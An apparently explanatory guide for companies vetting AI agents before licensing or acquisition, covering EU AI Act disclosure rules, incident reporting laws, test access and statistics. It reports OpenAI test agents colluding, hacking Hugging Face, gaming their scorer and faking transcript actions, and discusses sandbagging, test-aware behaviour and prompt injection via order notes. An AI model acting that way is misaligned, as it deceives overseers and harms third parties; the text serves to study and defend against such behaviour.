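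The certificates are still useful for what they cover. An agent that handles refunds may have access to names, addresses and payment details, so weak security could harm customers even if all its answers were correct. A seller with good procedures is also more likely to notice failures and keep records of them. But the buyer should read the full SOC 2 report, because a logo on a website won't show which product the auditor examined, what period the audit covered, or which controls failed. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also has a stated scope, which may not include the product on offer.

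A certificate also depends on the care of the auditor, whom the seller chooses and pays. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) warns that the market for SOC 2 reports is repeating the mistakes of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after its client Enron was found to have published false accounts. RISCPoint has a commercial interest in this market, and its press release doesn't show how many reports are unreliable. But the auditor's conflict of interest is real, and Takata's customers had already learned what can happen when buyers rely on reports without seeing the records behind them. A buyer can at least check that the auditor holds a licence and ask how it tested the most important controls.

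### What EU law makes sellers disclose

The EU's AI Act turns some of these requests into legal duties. Article 53 applies to developers of general-purpose AI models, a category that covers most foundation models. They must provide documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation has to give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and it must include at least the items in Annex XII of the Act:

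- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system that can use it
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and the ways the developer distributes the model
- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the type and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected and prepared it

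Some of this information goes beyond what developers tell the public. Annex XII includes a model's size and architecture, but Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI all scored zero in the part of the transparency index that covers such basic facts, according to Stanford CRFM. However, Article 53 also protects trade secrets, so a developer may still dispute how much detail it owes.

Annex XII does not mention safety test results. The developer has to record its evaluation results in separate technical documents, which the EU's AI Office and national regulators can request. A buyer has no such right. The buyer could argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without some test results, but it would be safer to write the request into the contract.

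The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a standard way to meet these duties. It includes a model documentation form, which marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national regulators or companies that build on the model. Developers that sign the code also promise to answer those companies' reasonable requests for more information, normally within 14 days. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) points out that the code is voluntary, so a buyer should check whether the system's developer has signed it. *MÖVE* turned the code's requirements into a checklist for comparing models' documentation, and a buyer could do the same.

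These rights belong to companies that build AI systems on a model. A company that licenses a finished customer-service agent and only uses it has no right under Article 53 to documentation from the foundation model's developer. The agent's seller has that right, so the buyer would need a contract that requires the seller to request the documentation and pass on what confidentiality allows.

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The company legally responsible for the system must have a written agreement with each component supplier. A buyer can become that company by putting its own name on the system or substantially changing it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply with the Act. Technical access could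 include running tests, which documents cannot replace. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

The duty in Article 25(4) does not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* summarises. The last row of the table lists the new dates, taken from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with extra time for older models.

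| Duty | Who receives the information | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation under Article 53 and Annex XII | Companies building AI systems on the model | Since 2 August 2025; from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Summary of training content under Article 53 | The public | The same dates |
| Technical documents, including evaluation results, under Article 53 | The AI Office and national regulators, on request | The same dates |
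| Written agreement under Article 25(4) | The company responsible for a high-risk system | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit; from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety laws |

Developers of openly released models are exempt from the first and third of these duties if their licence and published information meet certain conditions, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to treat it as a systemic risk. They must still publish the summary of training content.

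A buyer signing a three-year contract for a recruitment tool in late 2026 should include the terms that Article 25(4) will require, because the contract will still be running when the duty begins. An ordinary customer-service agent would probably not count as high-risk, so its buyer would have to negotiate for the same help without a legal requirement to rely on. Buyers outside the EU may face a similar problem. Okoro and Radeljić note that sellers may refuse to give these buyers complete information because of intellectual property or security, or because the contract gives the buyers few rights to it.

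### Audits under the White House accord

Large US developers may soon have outside auditors as well. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

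These audits could give buyers an outsider's view of how a developer manages safety, which a SOC 2 report does not provide. An audit of internal controls alone would have the same weakness as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Buyers would gain more if the auditors also tested the models and customers could read the findings. A company negotiating a licence with one of the six could ask now for the auditor's report, or at least a summary, and for notice of any serious problem the auditor finds. A company buying from a smaller seller would benefit only if the product runs on a model from one of the six, and even then the audit would not cover anything the seller had added.

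## Checking a system's incident history

A system's incident history is evidence of how it has behaved with real customers, while the seller's documents describe how it should behave. Nobody keeps a complete history of any AI system, so a buyer has to piece one together from several sources.

| Where to look | What a buyer may find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database and similar collections | News reports of harm, grouped by event | They miss whatever journalists missed |
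| Court dockets | Complaints, and sometimes the seller's internal documents | Allegations may be untrue, and settlements are often secret |
| Regulators' files | Open inquiries, findings and fines | The evidence may stay confidential |
| Security advisories | A flaw, the versions it affects and the fix | They rarely cover harmful answers |
| US crash reports | Crashes involving automated driving systems | They cover only vehicles |
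| US medical-device reports | Malfunctions, injuries and deaths | A report does not prove that the device caused the harm |
| System cards | Failures the developer saw in testing or internal use | The developer chooses what to include |
| The seller's own logs | Failures and complaints that never became public | The buyer needs the seller's permission |

The AI Incident Database is free to search, but it draws mostly on the news, so it works best for events that made headlines. The customer-service agent's 200 serious failures a year might produce one news story or none.

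The OECD runs a similar monitor, which uses AI to summarise and classify events. One entry, *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), is about sexualised images from Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, which the rocket company SpaceX bought in February 2026. The entry is dated to SpaceX's public prospectus in May, months after the images spread. It also attributes more than $500 million in litigation reserves to the images, although some of that money may be unrelated. A buyer should use such an entry to find the original documents and rely on those.

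Court dockets can point to problems inside a company. For example, a former xAI engineer has sued in California, alleging that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok's safety and bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The allegation may be wrong, but a company negotiating with xAI could ask what he reported and how xAI responded.

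### What a useful record contains

Suppose the seller of the customer-service agent discloses that the agent once gave customers' addresses to strangers. The buyer can't do much with that sentence alone. A useful record would also contain:

- **Version:** release 3.1 of the agent, and the foundation model it ran on
- **Configuration:** the order-lookup tool was on, and no filter checked the answers for personal data
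- **Exposure:** 12 cases in 400,000 conversations
- **Cause:** the tool matched customers by surname
- **Fix:** the tool now requires an order number
- **Evidence that the fix worked:** the seller replayed the 12 conversations and 5,000 similar ones, and the agent disclosed no addresses

The buyer can use the version and configuration to tell whether its own copy would have the same defect. It can use the cause to decide where else to look, such as in other tools that match people by name. If the seller can't provide results from replaying the incident, the buyer should run the replay itself before launch.

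The buyer should also ask about near misses, such as a wrong refund that an employee stopped in time. It can also ask the seller for a warranty that its list of incidents is complete.

### Why raw counts mislead

Suppose the buyer is choosing between two sellers. Over the past year, seller A recorded 40 serious failures in the 20 million conversations its agent handled, and seller B recorded 4 in 200,000.

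Seller A: 40 ÷ 20 million = 2 recorded failures per million conversations

Seller B: 4 ÷ 200,000 = 20 recorded failures per million conversations

B has the shorter record but ten times the recorded failure rate. The ranking could flip again once the buyer learns how each seller finds failures. If B's staff review every conversation, its 4 recorded failures may be all there were. If A counts only the failures that customers complain about, and 1 in 20 customers complains, A had about 800 failures, or 40 per million, which is twice B's rate.

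A clean public record is also weaker evidence of safety when a system has been used less. Gizmodo's *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now* cites a Reuters review of US government records for 2025, which found more than 400 uses of AI with a named supplier. OpenAI was involved in 234 of them and xAI in 3. Suppose, for illustration, that each use of OpenAI's systems had a 1% chance of a publicly reported incident during the year. OpenAI would then have about a 10% chance of no reported incidents (0.99^234). If each use of xAI's systems had a 10% chance of such an incident, xAI would still have about a 73% chance of none (0.9^3), so it would probably have the cleaner record despite the higher risk per use.

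The US road-safety regulator publishes crash reports for automated driving systems, and the Food and Drug Administration publishes reports about medical devices. Both agencies warn that their counts are not failure rates. To calculate a rate, a buyer needs usage figures from the seller for the same period and version as the incidents.

### Who has to report incidents

Several laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents, but the reports go to governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

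- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights
- death or injury because the developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

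New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will then have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It goes further than New York's law by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

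Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers different companies from the three state laws and a wider range of harm. The seller of a high-risk system must report deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A recruitment tool that unlawfully rejected disabled applicants could fall under Article 73 but would not fall under the state laws. The duty will have little effect until the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027.

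| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | What a buyer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The office's annual reports |
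| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national authority where the incident happened | No public register under Article 73 |

None of these laws gives a buyer the right to read individual reports, and SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. The buyer can use the contract to ask for copies and for prompt notice of any new report about the model it uses.

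Most failures that worry an ordinary buyer would never be reported to these authorities. A $20,000 loss caused by a customer-service agent is not a catastrophe, and the agent probably doesn't count as high-risk in the EU. A seller could therefore truthfully say it had never filed an incident report even if its agent failed seriously 200 times a year.

The EU Act also requires a buyer that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident to immediately tell the seller and then the authorities. The buyer should therefore agree with the seller in advance who will receive the warning and preserve the logs.

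### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

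OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test whether they could exploit software flaws. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. After the investigation, METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Hiding the solutions better would not remove that motive. A licensee may also accidentally give agents impossible tasks and check the results automatically. It could test for the problem by giving an agent some impossible tasks and seeing whether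 it reports that it failed or cheats.

METR also reported that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. OpenAI had switched off Sol's cybersecurity filters for the test, and METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. A company licensing Sol would therefore want to know whether those filters were on in its own service and whether anyone could switch them off. Sol's small share of the agents does not show that it was less likely to misbehave, because that share also depends on how many Sol agents OpenAI launched.

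METR looked at 533 agents that were using the message board before the attack and stayed active during it. More than 90% of them quickly joined the attack, even though agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. A buyer that runs many agents at once should check whether they can contact each other, including through shared software not designed for messaging.

The agents also tampered with the evidence. At least 96 of METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, or about 7%, contained faked actions, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. At Takata, executives altered the test records themselves, but an AI agent may be able to alter its own records without the seller knowing. A buyer that relies on the seller's logs should ask whether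 they are stored where the agent can't access them.

The investigation was only partly independent. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. It also admitted that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its judgement calls, though it stood by its findings. Because the transcripts were so long, METR relied heavily on agents running on Sol to read them, and it could not rule out that these agents had misled it.

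A licensee would also need to know whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. METR did not investigate this, and its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned repairs. On those points, a customer has to rely largely on OpenAI's own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate the report's key findings, but METR did not check the report. A customer could reasonably ask OpenAI to repeat the test on the model it now sells and share the result.

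### SpaceX and xAI

A buyer can quickly inherit problems from a seller's past incidents, as SpaceX did when it bought xAI on 2 February 2026. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). xAI owned the social network X, where Grok's sexualised images of women and children had spread in late 2025 and early 2026. One group of researchers estimated there were about 3 million such images, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026).

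SpaceX could have learned about this from the news. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026), published two days after the deal, reported that regulators were increasingly scrutinizing the images. Authorities in Britain, Canada, Brazil, France and California were among those that investigated, and Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry the same month.

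xAI had also announced a fix. In January it said it had added measures to block requests for sexualised images of real people. But in February Reuters reported that Grok still produced such images, even when users warned it that the people in them had not consented. NBC News found in April that Grok was still generating sexualised images publicly. A buyer that accepted the January announcement without testing Grok would have thought the problem was over.

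By April, SpaceX was warning investors in its own prospectus about allegations that people had used its AI products to make explicit images without consent, or sexualised images of children. It said it could lose access to some markets because of the inquiries, as had happened before. In its *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, the company warned that it might not find or resolve every AI failure before it happened. It also disclosed there an allegation that Grok had been susceptible to "data poisoning", in which someone plants harmful material in the data an AI system uses.

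A company considering licensing Grok could use these warnings to decide what to ask and test. The warnings are not predictions, however. Reuters notes that US securities law requires companies to disclose such risks, and that disclosing them also helps protect companies from later lawsuits.

The financial filings give a rough idea of the cost. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. In August 2026, its first quarterly report as a public company listed $354 million for losses that were "probable and reasonably estimable", according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026).

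Neither figure is the cost of Grok's images alone, because SpaceX's legal disputes also involved privacy, patents and content moderation on X (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*). The lower figure in August doesn't show that the risk had fallen, because a company can reduce such a reserve by paying a settlement. The reserve also leaves out losses that the company can't yet estimate or doesn't consider probable.

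New claims can arrive long after a deal closes. On 1 December, the Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported in *SpaceX遭两州起诉 AI业务1.7万亿估值面临考验* (2026) that Oregon and Virginia had sued SpaceX over non-consensual images on X and Grok, including child sexual abuse material. A company that only licensed Grok could also be sued if its product generated similar images.

The case is weaker evidence about whether due diligence works, because Elon Musk ran both SpaceX and xAI before the deal and did not need a questionnaire to learn about xAI's problems. An outside buyer would have had less information and more reason to demand a lower price or a tested fix.

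An outside buyer would also have had to question xAI's staff quickly. Most of the company's co-founders left between February and late March, according to a letter to the US securities regulator from SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds. The group, which owned no SpaceX shares and had criticised the company before, complained that SpaceX's filing did not mention the departures. In any acquisition, the people who handled past incidents may leave soon after closing, so the buyer should interview them and collect their records before it signs.

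## Access for testing, and how much a clean test shows

The buyer of the customer-service agent has read the seller's documents and the agent's incident history, but it still doesn't know how often the agent fails. To find out, it has to run its own tests or examine the seller's tests closely enough to rely on them. Either way, the buyer depends on what the seller lets it see.

### What each level of access can show

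| What the seller provides | What the buyer can find out | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of test results | What the seller says it tested and found | Whether the summary is accurate or complete |
| Raw results, including transcripts | How the system failed, and whether the seller counted correctly | Whether the seller ran other tests and left them out |
| The test cases | Whether the tests resemble the buyer's own use | How the system handles anything else |
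| Hosted access | How the system responds to the buyer's own cases | Whether it has rare or hidden failures that those cases don't trigger |
| Logs and safeguard settings | Which filters were on, what the agent did with its tools, and what went wrong with real customers | Why the model behaved as it did |
| Weights | Whether retraining or altering the model brings out behaviour that ordinary questions miss | What the model learned from |
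| Training data | Whether it contains the test questions, and which languages or customers it lacks | How the finished system behaves |

A summary of test results can be as brief as a yes or no. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) mention that OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Full transcripts are much more useful because they let a buyer see whether the model itself refused a dangerous request or a filter stopped it. Some developers report only results with their safeguards switched on, which makes a model look safer than it would be if somebody got around them.

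A seller can also keep the weights but supplement hosted access by showing testers the probability that the model gave to each possible next word. For example, an agent that must answer "approve" or "refuse" to a dubious refund request might refuse, but the tester can see that it gave "approve" a probability of 1 in 1,000. Without that number, the tester would have to repeat the request about 1,000 times to expect one wrong approval. This partly makes up for the lack of anything like Cpk for AI agents, because the tester can see how close a good answer came to being a bad one. The probabilities are less useful when a failure builds up over a long conversation and no single word decides it.

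Testers who have a model's weights can interfere with its internal activity or retrain it. According to Charnock and colleagues, these methods can uncover dangerous behaviour that questioning the model from outside misses. Such questioning is also an unreliable way to find a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted in a model to appear only when a particular trigger is present.

Testers often describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they disagree about what "grey-box" means. Charnock and colleagues use it for a partial view of the model's internal activity. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the logs, prompts and records of tool use that a company typically holds when it deploys another company's model. A buyer that negotiates "grey-box access" could therefore get something quite different from what it wanted, so the contract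 should instead list what the buyer will have access to.

Most outsiders get little beyond hosted access. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to models' internals, training data and internal test results as highly limited, and developers decide who gets it. Regulators may get more access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, describes an EU draft that would let the European Commission demand the weights and every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. Buyers have to negotiate for access, and a company acquiring the whole business has the most leverage. The lawyers writing for Bloomberg report that such buyers increasingly demand a "pedigree log" that traces every dataset behind the model.

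### Protecting both sides' secrets

The seller has good reasons to be careful about letting testers in. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, lists dangers that include theft of the model, stolen login details, and access that continues after the work has ended.

Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other industries that have similar worries. The buyer's staff can read test reports in a secure room at the seller's offices, with an escort and no wireless connections. Testers can use temporary accounts that close automatically and record which files they opened. They can also study the model's internal activity through an interface that leaves the weights on the seller's computers.

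If neither company wants to show its material to the other, both can show it to an independent testing firm. The firm runs the buyer's cases on the seller's system and reports the failures, without passing on the weights or the cases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside testers can also confirm a developer's results and add expertise the developer lacks. The buyer should help choose the firm, so that the testers don't answer only to the seller.

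The testers also need time. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model tests, but outside testers had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. A buyer that leaves testing to the last week before signing will have the same problem.

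The buyer should keep its test cases secret, because a seller that sees them in advance can tune the agent to pass them. Under hosted access, however, the cases go to the seller's computers as soon as the test begins. Some standard terms limit what the seller can then do with them. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar it from training models on what business customers send it, and OpenAI promised in its May 2025 agreement not to use such material to improve its services unless the customer agreed. The buyer should get a similar promise from the agent's seller. It should also write new cases after every failed test, because the seller will have used the old ones to make repairs.

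### What standard licence terms allow

Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms both leave customers to judge the output for themselves, so neither company has much basis for objecting to ordinary testing. Attacking the safeguards is riskier. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbade customers to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations", which good adversarial testers try to do. A customer that broke this rule could lose its access and the agreement's protection against claims for indirect losses.

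The rule also covered anyone using a product the customer had built. A seller whose agent ran on OpenAI's model could therefore breach its agreement by letting a buyer attack the agent. The buyer should get written permission from the seller and ask whether the model's developer has agreed too.

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to reverse engineer its services or use them to build competing products. The terms do not themselves forbid benchmarking or publishing the results, but they incorporate a separate usage policy that testers must also follow. Anthropic can suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes its services are under attack.

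The May 2026 terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explicitly allow benchmarking if the customer gives AWS all the information needed to replicate the benchmark and lets AWS test the customer's own products and publish the results. Read literally, the first condition applies even if the customer publishes nothing, so a buyer might have to hand over its held-out test cases. For services still in preview, AWS owns the customer's test observations and treats them as confidential.

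*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared five developers' terms from November 2025 and found that the restrictions varied substantially, which particularly complicates security research. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) had warned that developers might suspend the accounts of researchers who tested their models, and that few offered an adequate appeal. A suspension could shut down any product the company runs on the model, so the company should agree with the developer on a separate test account before testing starts.

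A company buying the whole business can negotiate for more. Reed Smith, a law firm, advises acquirers to ask for the seller's test logs and to get the right to run adversarial tests before closing. It also suggests agreeing in advance on what happens if the results are bad, such as repairs by a deadline, a lower price or a right to walk away. The firm gives no figures on how many acquirers obtain these rights.

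### Designing the test

In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), nine countries and the EU advise testers to define exactly what they are measuring before they run any tests. The guidance mainly covers tests of what a model can do and leaves attacks and AI agents to other documents, but this advice applies equally to the customer-service agent. The buyer might count a failure as serious if the agent reveals a customer's payment details to a stranger or recommends using a product in a way that could injure someone. It should write that definition down before testing, because otherwise staff who want the deal to go ahead may look at a bad answer and decide that it wasn't serious.

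The test conversations should resemble real ones. The buyer could draw a random sample from last year's customer conversations and remove the personal details, but keep the spelling mistakes and the anger. But a recorded customer can't react when the agent says something that the human employee didn't, so a person or another AI model has to play the customer from that point on.

The buyer should add adversarial cases, in which someone tries to make the agent fail. A caller might pretend to be the account holder's husband, or put a hidden instruction in an order's notes telling the agent to issue a refund. The buyer should count these results separately, because if 1 attack in 50 succeeds, that doesn't mean 1 customer in 50 will come to harm.

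The buyer also has to test the exact version it will use, connected to its own order system, refund tool and filters. Testing the model alone could overstate or understate the risk, because a filter may stop some failures, while a wrong output can lose the buyer money if the model has access to a refund tool.

Finally, someone has to grade the answers. A person would need 1,500 hours to read 30,000 conversations at three minutes each, so most buyers will want an AI model to do the grading. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing such a grader with human judgements on a representative sample. That comparison isn't enough when failures are rare. A random sample of 500 of the agent's conversations has about a 95% chance of containing no serious failure, so a grader that missed every failure could still agree with the humans on all 500.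 The buyer should also plant known failures among the conversations and see how many the grader catches.

### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose the agent gets through the whole test without a serious failure. The buyer can calculate how high the failure rate could still be. Let p be the chance of a serious failure in one conversation, and n the number of conversations in the test. Each conversation has a 1 − p chance of going well, so the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^n. The buyer looks for the failure rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

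(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the buyer would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n tests. Statisticians call 3/n the upper 95% confidence bound.

After 3,000 clean conversations, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. At 2 million conversations a year, that rate would mean 2,000 serious failures, costing $40 million. The agent's true rate is 1 in 10,000, so a test of 3,000 conversations will come back clean about 74% of the time (0.9999^3,000). The buyer will probably see a perfect score and then have about 200 serious failures in the first year.

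| Clean conversations | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate | Chance that the agent in the example passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 20,000 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 5% |

To show that the rate of serious failures is below 1 in 10,000, the buyer needs about 30,000 clean conversations. If the grader detects only 80% of serious failures, the buyer needs about 37,500, because detected failures occur at only 0.8 times the true rate. The seller's request limit on a hosted system may be too low for this many conversations, so the buyer should negotiate a higher limit before testing.

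This test is demanding even for a good agent. One that fails once in 100,000 conversations has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000. The buyer should keep any failure in the count, and one failure in 30,000 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 6,300. If the seller repairs the cause, the buyer has a new version, and the count restarts at zero.

The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the chance of failure in another. Suppose the buyer writes 300 scenarios and runs each one ten times. If the agent always handles the same scenario in the same way, the 3,000 runs provide only as much evidence as 300, and the bound is 1 in 100.

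The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are representative of those the agent will have with customers. An agent that makes no errors on requests from a quiet month may still make them in the weeks after Christmas, when more people want refunds.

A buyer can run a smaller test if it knows where serious failures can happen. Suppose they can happen only in conversations about refunds, which make up 5% of the total. An overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then mean a rate of 1 in 500 among refund conversations, and about 1,500 refund conversations without a serious failure are enough to show that the rate is lower. This works only if all other conversations are harmless, which the buyer could help to ensure by giving the agent no access to payments or personal data outside refund conversations.

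### When a model recognises the test

Even with a perfect sample, the buyer is still assuming that the agent treats customers as it treats testers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues whose title states its finding, *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) also report in *EvalDetectBench* that the most advanced models can often recognise a test.

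A model's recognising a test makes the result less reliable only if the model then behaves differently, which is harder to establish than the recognition itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception in tests in 2025, but Apollo Research, one of its outside testers, was concerned that the rates might be low partly because the model recognised it was being tested, according to Charnock and colleagues.

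A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, a model could pass a safety test by hiding its skill at breaking into computers. Reed Smith warns that sandbagging may emerge without anyone instructing the model to do it. The buyer of a customer-service agent has more reason to worry about an agent that is unusually careful whenever it suspects a test. Reed Smith advises acquirers to get a warranty that the seller's models contain nothing likely to detect a test and change their behaviour, but the seller may not know whether they do.

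Running more test conversations doesn't solve this problem. If the agent recognises all 30,000 as tests, a clean result shows only how it behaves when it recognises a test. The buyer can make recognition harder by using realistic names, orders and complaints. Li and colleagues have released software that measures how easily models can identify any test compatible with Inspect, a widely available testing program. If models easily identify the buyer's test, the buyer should put less weight on a clean result, although easy identification wouldn't prove that the agent behaves worse with customers.

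Access to a model's reasoning and weights also helps. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester who can read it may find remarks about being tested or signs that the model is holding back. Testers with the weights can also look for signs of dishonesty in the model's internal activity. Neither method is conclusive, because a model may not write down everything that influences its answer, and researchers still can't interpret internal activity reliably.

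For most buyers, the best check is a trial on real requests, in which the agent drafts each reply and an employee decides whether to send it. The agent in the example would handle about 5,500 conversations a day, so a trial of 30,000 would take less than a week if the buyer had enough staff to check them. The agent might still detect signs of a test if its refunds never went through, so the trial should use the real tools, with an employee approving each action.

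The buyer can then compare the results of the trial with those of the test. Suppose the agent had no serious failures in 30,000 test conversations but six in its first 30,000 real ones. If the true failure rate were the same in both, each failure would be equally likely to occur in either batch, and all six would occur in the real conversations only 1 time in 64. The buyer should suspect that its test conversations were unlike the real ones, or that the agent had recognised the test.

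## Three cases of buyers' testing: Rite Aid, US hospitals and the US government

A trial helps a buyer only if someone measures the system's errors. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid tested facial recognition in a few stores before extending it to many more. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, Rite Aid never measured how often the system was wrong.

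### Rite Aid

Rite Aid used facial recognition between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. According to the FTC's complaint (2023), employees added photographs of suspects to a watchlist, and the system compared camera images of everyone who came into the store with those photographs. When a comparison scored above a threshold Rite Aid had chosen with its sellers, the system sent an alert to employees' phones. Most watchlist entries included instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one.

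Rite Aid used two sellers, and the FTC alleged that it asked neither for evidence of accuracy. In its contract, the first seller refused to promise that its facial recognition was accurate or reliable and accepted no responsibility if the system mistook one person for another. Sellers often disclaim accuracy, but Rite Aid was using this system to decide whom to throw out of its stores, so it had a strong reason to run its own tests. By the time it changed sellers, it knew or should have known that the system produced many false alerts, yet it did not ask the new seller for test results. The new seller's alerts warned that a match was only "probable" and advised discretion.

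The FTC's evidence of false matches came largely from Rite Aid's own records for December 2019 to July 2020. Employees had logged thousands of false alerts. More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the photograph. Over five days, one photograph set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. Employees in the Bronx uploaded another in May 2020, and by July it had set off more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of those 1,000-plus alerts, and every recorded outcome was a bad match.

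Nobody can calculate an error rate from these records, because employees left about two thirds of all alerts in that period without a recorded outcome and may have been more likely to record outcomes for the embarrassing ones. But the distances between alerts are still strong evidence of errors, because one shoplifter could not have been in New York and California on the same day as often as the system indicated.

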